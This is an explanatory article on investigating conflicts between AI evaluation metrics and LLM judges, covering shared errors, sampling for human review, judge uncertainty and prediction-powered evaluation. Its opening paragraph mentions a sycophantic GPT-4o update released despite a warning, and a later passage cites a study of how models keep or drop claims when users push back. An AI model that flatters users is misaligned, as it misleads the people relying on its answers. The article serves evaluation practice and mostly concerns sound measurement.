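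The highest priority for investigation is a model that passes on its average score but fails a direct check, because the direct check points to a specific output that someone can read, while the average may hide it. OpenAI overruled a warning of this kind when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. When a model fails on the average but passes the direct check, the metric behind the average is often too strict. Exact match, for example, rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

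A direct check should get this priority only if it raises few false alarms. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compared how a conventional machine-learning model and the language model GPT-OSS-120B detect money laundering. The table regroups the paper's counts of transactions on which the two models disagreed by which model flagged them.

| Flagged by | Transactions | Illicit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 2,474 | 410 (17%) |
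| Conventional model only | 82 | 59 (72%) |

A reviewer with little time should start with the 82, although most of the illicit transactions are in the larger group. The percentages come from a selected sample and would differ in ordinary traffic.

Discordant cases that cluster in one subgroup probably have a common cause, which also makes them easier to fix. If 65 of 1,000 answers are discordant and 100 are in Swahili, six or seven of the discordant answers would be in Swahili by chance. Finding twenty would suggest that either the model or one of the metrics has a problem with Swahili. An evaluator who searches hundreds of subgroups will find some clusters by chance, so the results need to be corrected for multiple comparisons.

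It matters whether a gap between metrics persists, because the largest of many gaps is partly due to luck and usually shrinks when the evaluator measures again. A single severe failure, however, is enough to justify an investigation.

A metric can expose another's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. A judge from a different company may add little. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between leading models from the same provider. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, so a weaker judge can be a more useful second check than another leading one.

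A different kind of judge does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, got confidently wrong. Three LLM judges repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, so some of the shared errors may come from doubtful labels.

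When metrics disagree, how much to trust each one depends partly on whether the model was recently optimised for it. Selecting models by a metric inflates their scores on it, so a poor result on a metric that played no part in development is more credible than usual.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are real failures. Two checks each catch 70% of the failures and wrongly flag 3% of the good outputs, and their errors are independent. Each failure then has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of being caught by both checks, a 42% chance of being caught by exactly one, and a 9% chance of being missed by both. The middle columns of the table give the expected counts. The last two columns show what happens if the checks instead catch the same 14 failures and miss the same 6.

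| Verdicts | Outputs, independent checks | Failures among them | Outputs, same 6 missed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 11 | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Only one flags | 65 | 8 | 57 | 0 |
| Both pass | 924 | 2 | 928 | 6 |

With independent checks, a reviewer finds about one failure for every 8 discordant outputs, compared with one for every 50 outputs chosen at random. The 11 outputs that both checks flag should still come first, since nearly all of them are failures.

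When the two checks miss the same failures, each still catches 70%, so neither looks worse on its own. They disagree on 57 outputs, down from 65, and all 57 are good. The drop looks like an improvement, but a developer who investigated only disagreements would review 57 false alarms and release a model with 6 undetected failures.

Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the outputs that pass both checks. The sample may have to be large. With 6 failures among 928 such outputs, a sample of 100 has about a 50% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of about 365 has a 95% chance.

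### Shared errors in company reports

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) found this problem in a system that extracts data from American companies' annual reports. Four open-weight models looked for numerical limits in debt agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then had separate models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the reports in full. These models confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four original models had found one. They also found a limit in 16 of the 220 reports where all four had found none, or about 5% after adjusting for how Gun drew the sample. At that rate, a random sample of 60 such reports would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

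All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the one that determined which passages they received. Comparing the models could not reveal these misses, because a shared error cancels out. For example, if the true value is 100 and a shared rule lowers every answer by 20, two models with additional errors of +1 and −2 would answer 81 and 78. The difference of 3 reflects only the models' own errors.

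Gun tested this by changing one shared rule so that limits found in attached debt agreements also counted. The share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The new rule also reduced the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s from about 13 points to under 8, so changing a shared rule can alter a research finding with little effect on how often the models agree.

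The 5% figure depends on a broad definition of a limit and falls to about 1% under a narrow one. The readers were language models, which may also have made errors.

Disagreement between judges sometimes reveals only some of their errors. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They gave different wrong answers on 22 of the 51, so comparing their answers would have flagged those pairs, but they all gave the same wrong answer on the other 29.

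### From a conflict to a decision

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and an LLM judge gives it a high average score. A program that checks doses fails 30 of the answers the judge passed. A wrong dose can injure someone, so the developer investigates.

1. **Fix the thresholds.** Before reading any cases, the investigators write down the pass mark for each metric, how many cases they will review and what result would block the release. Otherwise they could move a pass mark until the conflict disappeared.
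2. **List the discordant cases.** They include conflicts in both directions and add random samples of the answers that pass both checks and the answers that fail both.
3. **Review the cases blind.** Two pharmacists separately read all the answers in mixed order, without seeing the scores or each other's verdicts.
4. **Classify the causes.** Of the 30 answers, 18 contain a wrong dose. In 7, the dose is right but in a unit the program cannot read. In 5, the question is too vague to have one right answer. The causes are therefore a model failure, a faulty metric and faulty test items.
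5. **Test the suspected cause on new cases.** Of the 18 wrong doses, 14 come from questions that give a child's weight in pounds. The investigators write 100 new pairs of questions that differ only in whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms. If the model gets 30% of the pound questions wrong and 2% of the kilogram ones, the explanation holds. If it does equally badly on both, the cause lies elsewhere.
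6. **Decide on release, repair or a change of metric.** The developer holds the release and repairs the model. It also corrects the program's handling of units, then scores the old and repaired models with the corrected program on further new questions. If all 30 conflicts had come from units, changing the metric would have been enough.

Blind reviewers can still make mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, two experts working independently gave the same label 77.5% of the time (kappa 0.58). Agreement can also depend on the number of possible answers. On cases where the experts agreed about what had happened to the model's claim, an LLM judge matched them 44.9% of the time with four possible answers, but 85.2% of the time when the answers were merged into "kept" and "dropped". Reviewers should therefore answer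 the simplest question that the decision requires, such as whether a dose is safe.

Another LLM judge is a poor substitute for human reviewers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people assess legal reasoning about human rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, but even the best LLM judge had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking.

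The pattern of scores can help locate a cause. Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, present 13 metrics for systems that answer questions about data with a chart and an explanation. They compared each metric's score for a response with that metric's usual range, and used the metric with the largest drop to identify the likely location of the fault. In one conversation, the system left out a year filter from the previous question, and only the score for filters fell sharply.

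On 54 failures with a well-defined cause like this, the method was at least 90% accurate. Vaguer faults, such as an assumption the explanation did not mention, lowered several scores at once. The test had only 5 to 11 examples of each type of failure, but the method takes little extra work once an evaluator has the separate scores.

### Choosing cases for human review

Using disagreement to decide what people should label dates back to at least 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee. In this method, several learners train on the same examples and then request a label for a case on which they disagree. One test problem was finding a hidden threshold on a line. Suppose the examples so far show that the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All learners that fit these examples agree about points outside that interval, so only a label inside it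 adds information. A randomly chosen point falls there just 10% of the time. In the paper's analysis, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with random examples.

The method assumes that at least some of the possible learners are right. If the true rule had two thresholds, all the learners in the example could be wrong about the same points, and because they agreed, those points would never be checked. An evaluator faces the same risk when all the metrics miss the same failure.

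Recent methods apply a similar idea to LLM judges, using a judge's uncertainty to decide which verdicts to accept. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave a judge examples of different people's preferences, had it imitate five annotators and measured how closely the imitations agreed. If agreement was too low, the case went to a stronger and more expensive model. If agreement was still too low with the strongest model, the system gave no verdict, leaving the case for a person.

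They set the thresholds using a few hundred human-labelled cases. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the system judged 79.1% of cases and matched human preferences in more than 80% of those. A harder test required 90% agreement with humans on summaries. The system met that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but judged only 55.7% of the cases. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever it assigned that judgment a high probability met the target in only 42% of splits.

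Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask a judge to compare two answers in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the verdict counts as uncertain. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α, they choose the most permissive threshold for which

(wrong verdicts accepted) − α × (all verdicts accepted) ≤ −1

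on a set of labelled cases. With α at 10%, a threshold that accepts 100 verdicts qualifies only if at most 9 are wrong. In their tests, the actual error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from preferences to factual verdicts.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. An overall error limit is also a weak safeguard against rare failures. A judge that passed all 1,000 outputs in the worked example would be wrong on 2% of them, well within a 10% limit, but would miss every failure. A safety evaluation needs a separate limit on the share of failures missed.

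A judge can also be uncertain for reasons that more labels cannot resolve. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement among experts + the judge's ignorance of what experts think

If experts are evenly split on an item and the judge already predicts that split, total uncertainty is high, but another label wouldn't reduce it. Lail estimates the part of the uncertainty that another label could reduce, using a measure from the 2011 method BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), and sends the items with the highest values to experts.

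The test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the items went to experts, ranking by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method. The results also support ignoring the judge's stated confidence, which averaged above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were poor.

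Disagreement among experts during an investigation may mean that the instructions are unclear. If they are, the developer should revise them before collecting more labels.

### Combining metrics with human ratings

When two metrics disagree about which of two models is better, people can settle the question, but rating enough outputs is expensive. Prediction-powered evaluation, which Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply to machine translation, combines a small number of human ratings with metric scores for many more outputs. It estimates model A's lead over model B as

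λ × M_unrated + (H_rated − λ × M_rated).

H_rated is A's average lead in the human ratings. M_rated is its average lead in the metric's scores on the same outputs, and M_unrated is its average lead in those scores on the outputs people didn't rate. The number λ sets how much the metric contributes.

Suppose people rate 100 pairs of translations and put A ahead by 1 point. The metric puts A ahead by 4 points on those pairs and by 5 points on another 900. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 2.5 + (1 − 2) = 1.5 points. The metric exaggerates A's lead, but the part in brackets corrects for that. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased.

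The share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric score differences. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of the ratings, and saving half would require 0.71. On six translation datasets, the best metric saved between 9% and 19%, and BLEU saved between 0.3% and 4%. These savings are modest, but relying on a metric alone can be much worse. With one LLM judge and no human ratings, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

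Prediction-powered evaluation corrects a metric with human ratings, whereas MINTADJUST uses only other metrics. The human-rated outputs must be a random sample, so an evaluator cannot use ratings of cases chosen because the metrics disagreed. The evaluator therefore needs one sample to find failures and another to estimate averages. With very few ratings, the standard significance test can give too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues found a permutation test more reliable.

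### Should conflicting metrics become one score?

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) give three reasons why developers should keep conflicting metrics. Different metrics can represent different people's values, each can capture a part of a concept that the others miss, and training for several at once can discourage a model from exploiting the weaknesses of one.

Their main example is fairness, where some conflicts are mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a medical test is used on two groups, and in both it finds 80% of the people who are ill and is right about 80% of the people it flags. If a share *p* of a group is ill, the share of healthy people it wrongly flags must be

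false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8.

If half of one group and a fifth of the other are ill, the rates are 20% and 5%. The test's results are equal across the groups on two measures and unequal on the third. Investigating the test for a hidden fault would be pointless, because the formula explains the conflict. The developer must decide which inequality matters most, or accept small differences on all three. Dai and Xiao cite research on 18 datasets that found many models that came close to satisfying several such measures at once.

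The argument from values is convincing for contested ideas such as fairness and political neutrality, but it does not justify keeping a faulty metric, such as a scorer that labels nearly every answer unsafe. The argument about training has a drawback that Dai and Xiao do not consider, since optimising for every metric leaves none for checking whether the gains are real.

Averaging metrics into a single score can hide the conflict that matters. In one of Palani and Setlur's examples, a user asked for the ten most profitable customers and the system charted sales instead of profit. The eight chart metrics still averaged 89%, although the score for choosing the right data fields was only 50%. There is still a good case for a single score, because a release is a yes-or-no decision, regulators and buyers want a clear standard, and a developer with ten metrics can advertise whichever one looks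 best.

A developer can keep the metrics separate and still have one clear decision rule. Dai and Xiao recommend setting an acceptable range for each metric based on the application's risks, and documenting what each metric measures and whose values it reflects. A model would then pass only if every score was within its range.

Each additional range a model must meet makes a sound model more likely to fail by chance, so strict minimums make most sense for the few metrics that detect severe failures. An average can summarise the rest.

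### False alarms, cost and convenient metrics

Most disagreements are false alarms, and reviewers who see too many may stop reading carefully. In the worked example, 57 of the 65 outputs on which the metrics disagreed were fine. Palani and Setlur examined 36 responses on which their metrics differed clearly from older ones that compare a response with a reference answer. In 44%, the response was a valid alternative, and in 32% it gave the required information in other words. Only 24% involved a real error, which they attribute to the metrics.

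Reading eight outputs to find one failure is still reasonable if the failure could injure someone, but the ratio gets much worse as failures become rarer. With 2 failures in 1,000 outputs instead of 20, the same two checks would disagree on about 59 outputs, and only about one in 70 of those would be a failure. Reducing each check's false flags from 3% to 0.3% would bring this back to about one in eight. For rare failures, making the checks more precise is therefore a better use of time than reading every output on which they disagree.

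Human review also takes a lot of time. If each output takes ten minutes, reviewing the 76 flagged outputs and 365 agreed passes in the worked example takes about 74 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 outputs. Larger systems save more time, because the sample of agreed passes can stay the same size. A random sample of about 300 agreed passes has a 95% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of them, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. The number of outputs on which the metrics disagree does grow, and on a large system reviewers would have to sample from those too, starting with the most severe potential failures.

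Developers may also use an investigation to get rid of an inconvenient metric. They could closely examine only the metrics their model fails and drop any that have faults. Even if every fault were real, the remaining metrics would favour the model. To prevent this, developers should examine passes as closely as fails and apply every correction to all the models they compare, including older and competing models. They should also publish the scores before and after each correction. These safeguards work best if someone outside the development team sets the pass marks and selects the cases for review, since the team could otherwise choose both to suit its model.
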